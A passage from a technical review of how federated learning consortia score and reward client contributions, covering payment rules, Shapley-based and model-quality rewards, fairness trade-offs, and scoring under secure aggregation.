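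Splitting a budget in proportion to scores works as long as no score is negative. Suppose three hospitals score 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and the budget is $10,000. The formula gives them $8,000, $4,000 and −$2,000, so the third hospital would owe money for taking part. Few hospitals would sign such a contract, especially if the −0.1 might be noise.

One repair is to treat negative scores as zero, which gives $6,667, $3,333 and $0. Another is to subtract the lowest score from every score first, which gives $6,250, $3,750 and $0. The two look similar here, but subtraction goes wrong when every client helps. If $m$ is the lowest score, the rule becomes

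$$p_i = B\,\frac{\phi_i - m}{\sum_j (\phi_j - m)}$$

The client with the lowest score has $\phi_i = m$, so it always gets nothing, however useful its data is. Hospitals with scores of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29 would get $5,000, $5,000 and $0. If a fourth client with worthless data and a score of zero joined, subtracting the lowest score would change nothing, and the third hospital's pay would rise to $3,258. The third hospital would therefore gain by inviting a client that contributes nothing. If all the scores are equal, the rule is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

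Treating negative scores as zero has a smaller flaw. A client with useless data might, by chance, score 0.02 in one project and −0.02 in the next. Because it is paid for the first score but not charged for the second, it makes money on average despite contributing nothing.

Proportional shares also become extreme when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Scores of 0.11 and −0.10 add up to 0.01, so one client would receive $110,000 from a $10,000 budget and the other would owe $100,000. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* rescales its scores in the same way and proposes a substitute score if the total is exactly zero, but a total near zero, such as 0.01, is much more likely and nearly as bad.

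### Clients with costs of their own

None of these rules accounts for what it costs a client to take part. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a server that has a fixed budget $B$ but doesn't know the clients' costs. Each client joins if its payment would exceed its cost. If $S$ is the set of clients that have joined, the server could pay each one $B\,\phi_i(S)/v(S)$, where $\phi_i(S)$ is its Shapley value among those clients. Anagnostides and colleagues found that this rule sometimes has no stable outcome, meaning that whichever clients have joined, either one of them would gain by leaving or another would gain by joining.

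A rule based on the leave-one-out score always has a stable outcome, provided that extra clients never lower utility and add less to larger groups:

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)}$$

This is surprising, because leave-one-out payments drove both A and B away in the duplicate-data game. But only one of them leaves if the clients decide one at a time. Suppose taking part costs each client $1,000 and the budget is $10,000. With all three in, A and B get nothing and C gets $3,333. If A leaves, B's data is no longer a duplicate, so B's payment rises to $6,667 and B stays. The model is still at 0.9. Under Shapley payments, all three clients stay for $3,333 each, and they spend $3,000 to produce a model that two of them could have produced for $2,000.

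The leave-one-out rule avoids that waste, but the result seems unfair. A and B hold the same data, yet one earns $5,667 after costs while the other earns nothing because it happened to leave first.

Anagnostides and colleagues also show that if no client's cost is more than a fraction $\lambda$ of the budget, the model in a stable outcome reaches at least $(1-\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$ of the best value that a server that knew every client's cost could afford. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, this is 47%. They prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. A similar guarantee holds for Shapley payments if clients keep adjusting their decisions by learning from experience, so the objection to Shapley payments is mainly that clients' decisions may never stabilize.

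*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) concludes that if clients also have to report what data they hold, honest reports and a nearly efficient outcome require an outside budget or some sharing of costs.

### Does everyone gain by joining?

A payment scheme is individually rational if no client does worse in the project than it would alone. A project can meet this condition at the end and still fail it for most of the training. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, kept a running account for each client of the model's accuracy, minus the client's costs, plus its payments, compared with the accuracy it could reach alone. Their main payment rule comes from earlier work and has clients pay each other:

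$$p_i = \beta\,(k_i - \bar{k}_{-i})$$

Here $k_i$ is what client $i$ spends on its contribution (its amount of training data times its cost per unit), and $\bar{k}_{-i}$ is the average that the other clients spend. If three hospitals spend $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the first receives $750, the second receives nothing, and the third pays $750. The payments always add up to zero, but they compensate clients for effort regardless of whether their data was useful.

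Under this rule, between 79% and 100% of clients had a cumulative loss after 200 rounds. The comparison favors staying out, because it gives a client that does so a finished local model from the first round and doesn't count the training, while the shared model starts from random parameters. The early losses may not matter to a hospital that plans to use only the final model, but they matter more to a client that uses the model during training or can quit halfway.

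Meghrazi and colleagues first tried letting clients cut their contributions once their losses reached a limit. Contributing less saves a little money but can't make an untrained model accurate, so when the limit was small, contributions collapsed to zero in 56 of 57 runs. They then announced a grace period in advance, started counting losses only after it, and let each client fit a private last layer on top of the shared network. On CIFAR-10 with very different clients, an average of 88% of clients per round after the grace period did at least as well as they would have alone, compared with 14% in the original scheme. On MNIST with equally different clients, the figure was only 43%, because some clients already had perfect accuracy alone. No reward scheme can offer these clients a better model, so they need money or some other reason to join.

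### Better models for better contributors

If one hospital gets $1,000 more from a fixed budget, the others get $1,000 less. A model can be copied, so one hospital can have a better model without anyone else having a worse one. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, therefore drop the requirement that rewards add up to $v(N)$. Instead, at least one client must get the best model, worth $v(N)$, and nobody can get more. Their rule, known as $\rho$-Shapley, gives client $i$ a model worth

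$$r_i = v(N) \left( \frac{\phi_i}{\max_j \phi_j} \right)^{\rho}$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the scores matter. For Shapley values of 1, 2 and 4, which add up to $v(N) = 7$, the rewards are:

| $\rho$ | Client with score 1 | Client with score 2 | Client with score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

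Lowering $\rho$ improves everyone's model except the top scorer's, which is already the best available. Hospitals with separate patients might all agree to a low $\rho$. A company that competes with the other clients may want $\rho$ close to 1 to keep its lead over them.

Full proportionality can leave a client worse off than it would be alone. Sim and colleagues give an example in which client 1's data is worth 7, client 2's is worth 5, and both together are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. With $\rho = 1$, client 1 gets the full model, worth 8, and client 2 gets one worth 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could achieve without any help. Individual rationality requires

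$$\rho \leq \min_i \frac{\log(v(\{i\})/v(N))}{\log(\phi_i/\max_j \phi_j)}$$

over the clients that score below the maximum. Here the limit is 0.92, so a slight reduction is enough. Duplicates can lower it much further. If five hospitals hold copies of A's data in the duplicate-data game, each has a Shapley value of 0.12, while C still has 0.3. With $\rho = 1$, each of the five would get a model at 0.36, although each could reach 0.6 alone. The limit is now 0.44. A still lower $\rho$ may be necessary to stop groups of clients from leaving together.

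Sim and colleagues assume that a trusted party holds everyone's data and makes the weaker models. For each client, it trains a model on that client's true labels and noisy versions of everyone else's. With no noise, this gives the best model, and with unlimited noise it gives the model the client could have trained alone. The method therefore can't produce the model worth 4.8 in the example. They measure $v$ by how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the clients don't have to agree on test data. However, a model worth more on this scale doesn't always predict better. In their tests on diabetes and house prices, the rewarded model made worse predictions than the client's own about 15% of the time. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that weakens models by reducing the influence of the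 data instead of adding noise to labels.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps Sim and colleagues' approach but measures a client's contribution by proportional improvement. Raising a coalition's value from 1 to 2 counts for more than raising another's from 10 to 12, which favours clients that help low-value coalitions. Using proportional improvement is a choice about what to reward, as is setting the semivalue weights.

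### Sparser updates

In federated learning, no one holds all the data, so the server has to weaken what it sends out. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, had objected that giving everyone the same model may be unfair to clients that contribute a lot. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, then proposed a method that works during training:

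1. The server rescales all updates to the same length and adds them up, weighting each by the client's current score $r_i$.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between each client's update and this combined update.
3. It mixes the similarity into the client's score, usually with 95% of the weight on the old score, and rescales the scores to add up to 1.
4. It sends each client the combined update with the smallest entries set to zero. Low scorers lose more entries.

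If the model has $D$ parameters, client $i$ keeps the largest

$$q_i = D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

entries, rounded down. A large $\beta$ makes the fractions nearly equal, so it does the same job as a small $\rho$.

In one test, five clients had 600 MNIST images each, and three of them had wrong labels:

| Client's wrong labels | Average score | Share of update entries removed |
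|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| None | 0.342 | 1.1% |

The clients with more wrong labels ended up with models farther from the server's and with higher training loss, as intended.

Xu and colleagues also report better accuracy. With ten clients holding different numbers of digits, accuracy averaged about 75%, compared with 53% for federated averaging. But the best client under federated averaging reached 93%. Federated averaging gives every client the same model, so the average and the best should be equal on a common test set. The clients probably trained further on their own data before the evaluation, in which case the 22-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

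Tastan and colleagues, whose class-by-class scores appeared earlier, use a simpler method. Tastan and colleagues send client $i$ a mixture of the shared model $w$ and its own model $w_i$:

$$\gamma_i w + (1 - \gamma_i) w_i$$

A client with $\gamma_i = 0.25$ moves only a quarter of the way towards the shared model. As with sparser updates, clients then no longer start each round from the same parameters. Federated averaging relies on a common starting point, so punishing a weak contributor this way may also make its next update less useful to the other clients.

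### Settling the difference in money

Giving clients weak models is also wasteful because the best model can be copied for free, and in medicine patients bear the loss. If clients can pay each other, they can all use the best model and use payments to account for their different contributions. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) calls a payment scheme fully reciprocal if every client's total benefit is at least its Shapley value, where utility is the sum of the model's value to each client.

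Suppose the values in Sim and colleagues' example are in thousands of dollars and both clients can use whatever model the data produces. Client 1's data alone is then worth 14 to the two clients combined, client 2's is worth 10, and both together are worth 16. The Shapley values are 10 for client 1 and 6 for client 2. If both clients use the full model, worth 8 to each, and client 2 pays client 1 $2,000, each ends up with its Shapley value. Alone, client 1 would have had 7 and client 2 would have had 5. This arrangement doesn't require weakening either client's model or giving the server a budget.

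The difficulty is pricing the model. Xu and colleagues doubt there is an obvious exchange rate between money and updates, and Sim and colleagues point out that many clients with valuable data have no money to pay for a model. Insurers could probably agree on a price more easily than public hospitals could.

### Scores as weights

Federated averaging weights clients by their number of records. Several methods use contribution scores instead, which gives clients with higher scores more influence over the model that everyone gets.

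Jiang and colleagues multiply (or add) the two factors described earlier: how much a client's update differs from the others', and how badly the others' model does on its data. Their training method, FedCE, adds up each client's scores over all rounds so far and divides by the total for all clients to get its weight. They tested it on outlining structures in eye and prostate images, with six clients each. The table shows the overlap with the correct outline, where 100 is perfect:

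| Data | Client's own model | Federated averaging | FedCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye images, average | 86.5 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| Eye images, client 5 | 79.8 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Prostate scans, average | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 |

Client 5, which had unusual images, did much better with FedCE than with federated averaging, but it would have done far better still by staying out of the federation. All six eye clients did worse with federated averaging than with their own models, and only three did better with FedCE than with their own models. On the prostate scans, the average gain was half a point.

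*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, by Kuznetsov and Wang, uses the server's validation data to decide which way the model should move. In each round, the method goes through these steps:

1. The server trains the current model briefly on its validation data. The change in the parameters is the reference update $u_{\text{val}}$.
2. It takes the plain average $u_S$ of the updates in each coalition $S$, and defines the coalition's utility as

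$$v_t(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert u_S - u_{\text{val}} \rVert^2 / \sigma_t}$$

3. It estimates the participants' Shapley values from 20 random orders and adds them to each client's running total.
4. It averages the updates with weights proportional to the running totals, treating negative totals as zero.

The scale $\sigma_t$ is normally the squared length of the reference update. A coalition whose update is zero then has a utility of 1/2, and one whose update matches the reference has a utility of 1.

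Kuznetsov and Wang tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 20 or 50 had systematically wrong labels. After 500 rounds, the method had higher accuracy and lower loss than federated averaging, leave-one-out weights and Xu and colleagues' cosine scores. The clients with wrong labels ended up with zero weight, but so did many honest clients with unusual data. Kuznetsov and Wang have not yet proved that training with these changing weights converges.

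A Shapley value can be a good score without being a good weight. Suppose A and B both send the update (1, 0), C sends (0, 1), and the reference is (0.5, 0.5). The trajectory Shapley values are 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.30 for C, because A and B are partly redundant. Weights proportional to these values are 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%, which give a combined update of (0.25, 0.75). Equal weights would have given (0.67, 0.33), which is closer to the reference. To match the reference, C should have twice the weight of A, but it has six times the weight. Later rounds may correct this, since the reference will then point more towards A and B's update.

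### How low scores can feed on themselves

Xu and colleagues use the same number $r_i$ as a client's score and as its weight in the combined update. The score measures similarity to that combined update, so a client with more weight pulls it closer and then scores higher. Let A and B send (1, 0) and C send (0, 1) in every round, start with equal weights, and leave out the smoothing to make the effect easy to see:

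| Round | Combined update | C's weight in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 20% |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.20) | 11% |
| 3 | (0.89, 0.11) | 6% |
| 4 | (0.94, 0.06) | 3% |

C's data stays the same throughout, but C loses influence because it had little in the round before. Smoothing slows the decline but doesn't reverse it.

Giving low scorers sparser versions of the combined update can make the loop stronger, because they then train from a poorer model and may send back less useful updates. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes a similar "rich get richer" effect when low contributors get older versions of the model, and has a setting to limit it. But if the setting equalises too much, contributing more brings no reward.

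In real training the updates change from round to round, so the loop isn't inevitable. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the best client's score started low but soon recovered. But in Kuznetsov and Wang's comparison, the cosine method gave many honest clients almost no weight and gave the largest weight to a client with wrong labels.

The trajectory Shapley value is less exposed, because neither the coalition averages nor the reference depends on the clients' weights. A client with zero weight can still regain weight, although it must first offset any negative total. FedCE should tend to correct itself, because as an unusual client gains weight, the shared model fits that client's data better, which reduces the error that raised its score.

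### Three meanings of fairness

All these methods aim for fairness, but Jiang and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers mean by the word:

| Meaning | What should match | Best argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in proportion to contribution | Each client's reward and what it added | Clients with valuable data can leave, and then everyone's model gets worse |
| Equal performance across clients | The model's accuracy at each client | A patient shouldn't get a worse diagnosis because of which hospital is nearby |
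| Equal treatment of social groups | Results for, say, men and women, across all clients | Errors harm people, and a group can do badly everywhere without any hospital standing out |

The last two are easy to confuse. If a model is 90% accurate for men and 70% for women, and half the patients at every hospital are women, it is 80% accurate at every hospital, so performance is equal across clients even though women get much worse results.

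All three conflict when a small hospital has rare patients. Suppose it has 200 patients, two large hospitals have 5,000 each, and the test set has the same mix. The small hospital's data raises accuracy on its own kind of patient by 40 percentage points and doesn't change accuracy on the others. Its score is 0.8 points, because its patients make up 2% of the test set. If the large hospitals together also improve accuracy on their own patients by 40 points, proportional payment gives the small hospital 2% of the budget. But equal performance requires giving it far more weight than its number of records would justify, which may somewhat reduce the large hospitals' accuracy.

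Aiming for equal treatment of groups could raise or lower the small hospital's weight. If the rare patients mostly belong to an ethnic minority, this aim is another reason to give the hospital more weight. But *Fairis* (2026) sets weights by how biased each client's own model is. In its worked example, three clients have bias scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. Subtracting each from 1.01 and rescaling gives weights of 9%, 44% and 47%. If the small hospital's model is the biased one, perhaps because it has so few records, the hospital would lose most of its influence under a rule meant to treat its patients fairly.

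Each meaning also fails if a consortium applies it too strictly. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that clients with plenty of good data gain nothing if the worst-off client determines the model, and that a malicious client could take over by pretending to have bad data. If weights depend only on the amount of data, large corporations can dominate training.

Xu and colleagues judge whether rewards are proportional to contributions by correlating clients' accuracy when they train alone with their accuracy in the federation. Jiang and colleagues use the same correlation to measure equal performance, although it would be undefined if all clients performed equally. On the eye images, the correlation was 0.888 for federated averaging and 0.889 for FedCE, even though client 5's result differed by more than 16 points between the two methods. A client's accuracy when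 it trains alone also doesn't measure its contribution, since A and B in the duplicate-data game do well alone but add nothing to each other.

Much of the conflict comes from using one reward for every purpose. Even if the small hospital gets only 2% of the money, its patients can still have the best model, and the server can weight the updates so that the model works for them. The choice is harder when the model is the only reward. For hospitals, setting $\rho$ close to zero then seems easier to defend than deliberately giving some patients worse diagnoses.

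### What consortia do in practice

MELLODY, a European drug discovery project, is one of the largest tests so far of whether competitors will train models together. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) lists Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK among its ten pharmaceutical companies. Over three years, they trained on data about more than 20 million small molecules and 40,000 biological tests. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, all ten contributed most of their accumulated discovery data.

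The companies were rewarded with better models. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains that each company built models for its own private tests on top of a shared representation. It therefore didn't need to agree with its competitors on what a good model was, and could compare the result with what it had achieved alone. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies improved their own models overall. The project planned to charge other drug companies fees for using the technology.

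Contribution scoring is already used in at least one deployed system. *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* describes a system that the Chinese company Yidu Cloud has used with eight medical institutions since March 2021. The system evaluates each institution's contribution and sends the best intermediate models back to the institutions for further training. This is a way to improve training without having to divide money.

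There seems to be no well-documented consortium that pays its members by contribution score. One explanation is that members don't need scores when each clearly gains and brings a lot of data. But the only consortia available to study are those whose members managed to agree. A good payment rule might have helped the groups that never formed or that broke up over who deserved what.

Paying by score would also have been technically difficult in MELLODDY. Most of the scores discussed so far require the server to have access to each client's update, but the platform combined the companies' gradients cryptographically after every training step (*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*).

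## How can clients be scored when the server cannot see their updates?

MELLODDY's platform had no individual clients' updates to score. In 2021, Pejó, Biczók and Ács described the conflict between measuring each client's contribution and hiding it to protect privacy. Some scoring is still possible because a client knows its own update and can run a few tests that the server can't.

### How updates leak data, and how masks hide them

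An attacker can sometimes read a record almost directly from a client's update. Suppose a client trains a linear model to predict blood pressure from age and weight, using data from one patient who is 50 years old and weighs 80 kg. If the prediction is too high by 3, the gradient of half the squared error is (3 × 50, 3 × 80, 3) = (150, 240, 3), where the last number is for the constant term. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the patient's age and weight. Real updates mix many patients and many layers, but an attacker can search for records that would have produced the update. *DisAgg* cites such attacks as the reason for secure aggregation.

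Secure aggregation usually works by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. Ma, Cao and Xiong (2021), in *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain*, describe the steps for three clients:

1. Each client creates a private key and publishes a matching public key. From its own private key and another client's public key, it computes a secret that only those two clients share.
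2. In each round, each pair of clients feeds its shared secret into a random number generator, and both get the same mask.
3. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

In the following example the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −5 becomes 95. A and B share the mask 71, A and C share 24, and B and C share 64.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
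| A | 5 | + 71 − 24 | 52 |
| B | 2 | + 64 − 71 | 95 |
| C | 9 | + 24 − 64 | 69 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 216, which wraps to 16 |

The server can compute that the updates add up to 16, but the 52 reveals nothing else about A's update, because with random masks A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99. If C disconnects before sending anything, the masks 24 and 64 don't cancel, and the server gets 47 instead of 7. Clients therefore give each other pieces of the secrets in advance, so that those still connected can help remove the leftover masks.

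The work grows with the number of pairs. Twelve hospitals form 66 pairs, which is manageable, but 100,000 phones form about 5 billion. Later protocols link each client to only a few others or give part of the work to a small committee. In *DisAgg*, each client splits its update into random-looking pieces and sends one to each committee member. Each member adds up the pieces it receives, and the server reconstructs the total from these partial sums. With 100,000 clients, *DisAgg* was 4.6 times as fast as the previous best protocol.

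### What each party can still compute

Suppose the model has one parameter, which was 40 before the round above and is 56 after it. The server can test these two models. Client A also knows its own update, 5, so it can build the model with only its own update (45) and the model with every update except its own (51). The corresponding models are 42 and 54 for B, and 49 and 47 for C.

With $n$ clients, this makes $2n + 2$ of the $2^n$ coalitions available: the empty one, the full one, each client alone, and each group that leaves out one client. Ten clients can test 22 of the 1,024 coalitions. Three clients can test all eight, so if they share their results, they can compute exact Shapley values for the round without showing anyone their updates.

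These models differ slightly from the ones behind the federated Shapley value, because Jaramillo Velez and colleagues divide each update by the number of clients before adding it. A's own training took the parameter from 40 to 55, but with three clients its "alone" model moves only a third of that distance, to 45. A client could correct for this, because it knows how many clients there are.

A more serious problem is that only A can test the models that involve A's update. The server sends every client the same test set, and each client reports its own results. Under secure aggregation, each client therefore calculates even its leave-one-out score itself, and the server can't check it.

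### Fair-Private: two comparisons and a rescaling

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that use only these models. The first, Fair-Private, averages what client $i$ adds to nobody and what it adds to everybody else:

$$a_i = \frac{\left[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \left[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\right]}{2}$$

It then rescales these averages so that they add up to the utility of the full group:

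$$\mathrm{FP}_i = v(N)\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

In the duplicate-data game, A and B each add 0.6 to an empty group and nothing to the group of all other clients, while C adds 0.3 in both cases. Each client's average is therefore 0.3, so Fair-Private gives the same scores as the Shapley value, whereas leave-one-out gave A and B zero.

Fair-Private no longer matches the Shapley value when there are more copies. If five hospitals hold A's data, each adds 0.6 on its own and nothing when it joins the others, so its average is still 0.3. All six clients, including C, now have equal averages, so Fair-Private scores each of them 0.15. The Shapley value would give the five copies 0.12 each and C 0.3. Fair-Private has therefore halved C's score because other clients hold duplicates of A's data.

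The rescaling makes the scores efficient but not linear. No score compatible with secure aggregation can be both if there are four or more clients and null clients must score zero. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues discuss this conflict in an appendix but don't prove it.

Linearity and the null-player condition together force a client's score to be a weighted sum of its marginal contributions. With four or more clients, only two of these are available, the contribution from joining nobody and the contribution from joining everybody else. Let $b$ be the weight on joining everybody else. Suppose the model is worth 1 if A and B both take part and 0 otherwise. Neither achieves anything alone, so each scores $b$, and the scores add up to 1 only if $b$ is 1/2. If the model needs A, B and C, all three score $b$, so $b$ has to be 1/3. No choice of $b$ works in both cases, and giving clients different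 weights doesn't help. With three clients, this conflict doesn't arise because C can test the model that A and B make together.

### Everybody-Else: scores from the other clients' reports

Under Fair-Private, a client can raise its score by exaggerating its results. The second score, Everybody-Else, therefore leaves a client's own results out of its score and uses the other clients' instead. Each client $j$ reports how much the others add to it, plus how much they achieve without it:

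$$r_j = \left[v(N) - v(\{j\})\right] + \left[v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(\emptyset)\right]$$

Client $i$'s score depends on the reports of everyone else:

$$\mathrm{EE}_i = v(N)\,\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} r_j}{(n-1)\sum_j r_j}$$

(The original definition includes other constants, which cancel in the rescaling.) With three clients, B's report covers A and C together, and C's report covers A and B together. A is the only client that both reports cover, so their sum should mostly reflect A's contribution.

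*Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning* (ERCIM News) describes an earlier version that needs no common test set. Clients therefore don't have to agree on the mix of test data, but a children's hospital would evaluate every other client on data from children.

Everybody-Else contains the same information as Fair-Private. If $v(\emptyset) = 0$, the definitions give $r_j = 2v(N) - 2a_j$, so a higher average $a_j$ means a lower report. If all clients are honest and the totals are positive, the two scores rank the clients in the same order.

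Their magnitudes are very different, as shown by an additive game in which clients A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2 and every coalition is worth the sum of its members' values. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues use this game to show that Everybody-Else violates the null-player condition. The last row of the table isn't in their paper but follows from their definitions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
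| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair-Private | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest report $r_j$ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Everybody-Else if B reports zero | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

A contributes nothing and gets a quarter of the total. In any additive game where client $i$ is worth $w_i$ and the group is worth $V$, the definitions give

$$\mathrm{EE}_i = \frac{(n-2)V + w_i}{(n-1)^2}$$

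The score therefore divides the differences between clients by $(n-1)^2$, which is 4 for three clients and 64 for nine. Suppose eight of nine clients are worth 1 each, the ninth adds nothing, and the budget is $10,000. Under Everybody-Else, the ninth gets $1,094 and the others get $1,113 each. Under Fair-Private, the ninth gets nothing and the others get $1,250 each.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider the loss of the null-player condition minor, because free riders can send noise instead of an easily detectable zero update. This means that clients who add exactly nothing may be rare, but it doesn't justify rewarding a client that adds nothing, or does harm, almost as much as the rest.

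### Lying to Everybody-Else

A second problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that B can raise its score from 1 to 1.5 by reporting zero. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call the method resistant to manipulation because the sum for B's score leaves out B's own report. But this resistance holds only before rescaling, because B's report counts in the sums for A and C, which are part of the total used for rescaling. When B reports zero, those sums and the total shrink, so B's rescaled score rises.

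Under Everybody-Else, a client that reports zero gets exactly $1/(n-1)$ of the total, whatever its data is worth, as long as the other reports don't add up to zero. If every client reports zero, the formula divides zero by zero. With nine clients of equal value, one client can raise its share from 11.1% to 12.5% by reporting zero, which amounts to claiming that it produced the whole model. The same claim under Fair-Private would raise its share to 53%. Everybody-Else therefore limits how much a client can gain by lying, but partly because it gives every client nearly the same share.

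Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower other clients' scores with a false report. In a test with six clients, one client's reports accounted for 27% to 31% of each other client's score. They suggest looking for unusual reports or taking a median instead of a sum. Either may be hard to do well, because each report concerns a different group of clients, so honest reports also differ. Clients can also inflate scores by manipulating their updates, according to *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025), and neither remedy addresses this.

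### Agreement with Shapley values

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the scores with two kinds of Shapley value, one calculated round by round from the updates and one from retraining every coalition. They used skin photographs, brain scans, tissue slides and CIFAR-10, each split unevenly among nine clients, and calculated the new scores in the tenth round. (Their printed Shapley formula multiplies by a binomial coefficient where it should divide by it, which must be a slip.) The table gives rank correlations:

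| Data | Round by round: leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Retrained: leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Both new scores did much better than leave-one-out, although they need only one more test per client. Their results were nearly identical, as expected from their definitions. Cosine similarity did far worse, and its correlations with the round-by-round values were between 0.00 and 0.21. But its printed formula compares whole models instead of updates, and those similarities would be high for every client because all clients start from the same model.

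Agreement with the round-by-round values falls as the number of clients grows. With fifteen clients instead of six, Fair-Private's correlation with those values fell from 0.94–0.98 to 0.84–0.87, and leave-one-out's fell from 0.74–0.93 to 0.43–0.68. This happens because the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The two comparisons in Fair-Private carry a third of that weight with six clients but only 13% with fifteen.

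The scores are also least reliable early in training. Fair-Private's correlations were between 0.79 and 0.88 in round 5, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 in round 15. A consortium that adds up scores over all rounds would therefore score clients least reliably in the early rounds, which usually account for the most credit.

The comparison of magnitudes is harder to interpret. Before measuring distances, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all the scores and divide the results by their mean. This turns 0.75, 1 and 1.25 into 0, 1 and 2, so in the additive game Everybody-Else would seem to match the Shapley values exactly. In any game where the totals are positive, this step should make the Everybody-Else and Fair-Private scores identical, and so equally far from the Shapley values. Yet for the brain scans, the distances were 0.775 for Everybody-Else and 0.205 for Fair-Private.

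The experiments may have differed from the printed method, for instance by subtracting the lowest score only when it was negative. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these distances aren't much help in choosing between the scores. The additive game is a better reason to prefer Fair-Private for payment, provided the clients report honestly.

### What other designs reveal and cost

Other methods avoid relying on clients' reports about themselves, reveal more than the overall sum, or do both. They also differ in what they produce:

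| Design | What others learn, beyond the shared model | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Private, Everybody-Else | Two test results per client | Two model tests per client | Scores that the server can't check |
| Quality inference | Nothing new, but the server must know who took part in each round | Almost none | A rough ranking |
| Group testing | The server sees sums over small groups | One round with about twice the usual traffic | A list of suspects |
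| Group scores on a blockchain | Every client sees each group's average model | Seconds for nine clients, but all of them repeat the work | Scores shared within groups |
| Encrypted Shapley value | The server sees each coalition's accuracy | Minutes to days for five clients | Federated Shapley values |

The scores themselves can also leak information about a client's data, whichever design produces them.

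### Quality inference

Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, noticed that if different clients take part in each round, the server can learn about them from how much the shared model improves. They use three rules:

- If a round improves the model more than the round before, everyone who took part in it gains a point.
- In that case, everyone who took part in the round before loses a point.
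- If a round makes the model worse, everyone who took part in it loses a point.

Suppose A and C take part in a round that improves accuracy by 4 percentage points, and B and C take part in the next, which improves it by 5. B's score rises by one, A's falls by one, and C's stays the same. A single comparison is mostly noise, but over many rounds clients with good data should end up with higher scores.

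Pejó and colleagues tested the rules over 100 rounds with 5, 25 and 100 clients, whose labels ranged from fully correct to fully random. In all 12 settings, the resulting ranking of clients correlated with the true ranking, though less strongly with more clients. Leave-one-out did better, but it needs individual updates. With five clients, a client that reversed its updates scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average, but with 100 clients the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Free riders that sent zeros were harder to detect, and in one setting with 25 clients, two of them scored slightly above the honest average.

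The method adds almost no overhead, but it fails when every client takes part in every round, because all clients then gain and lose the same points. It therefore cannot distinguish between twelve hospitals that always train together. Pejó and colleagues themselves call the leak "a bug, rather than a feature" of federated learning, and recommend full participation as the simplest way to stop it.

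### Group testing

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. It puts the clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each, so the server sees one combined model per group. Suppose the first group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and the second contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If the first group's model is bad and the second's is good, then clients 2, 3 and 5 are probably fine, and the problem is client 1, client 4 or both.

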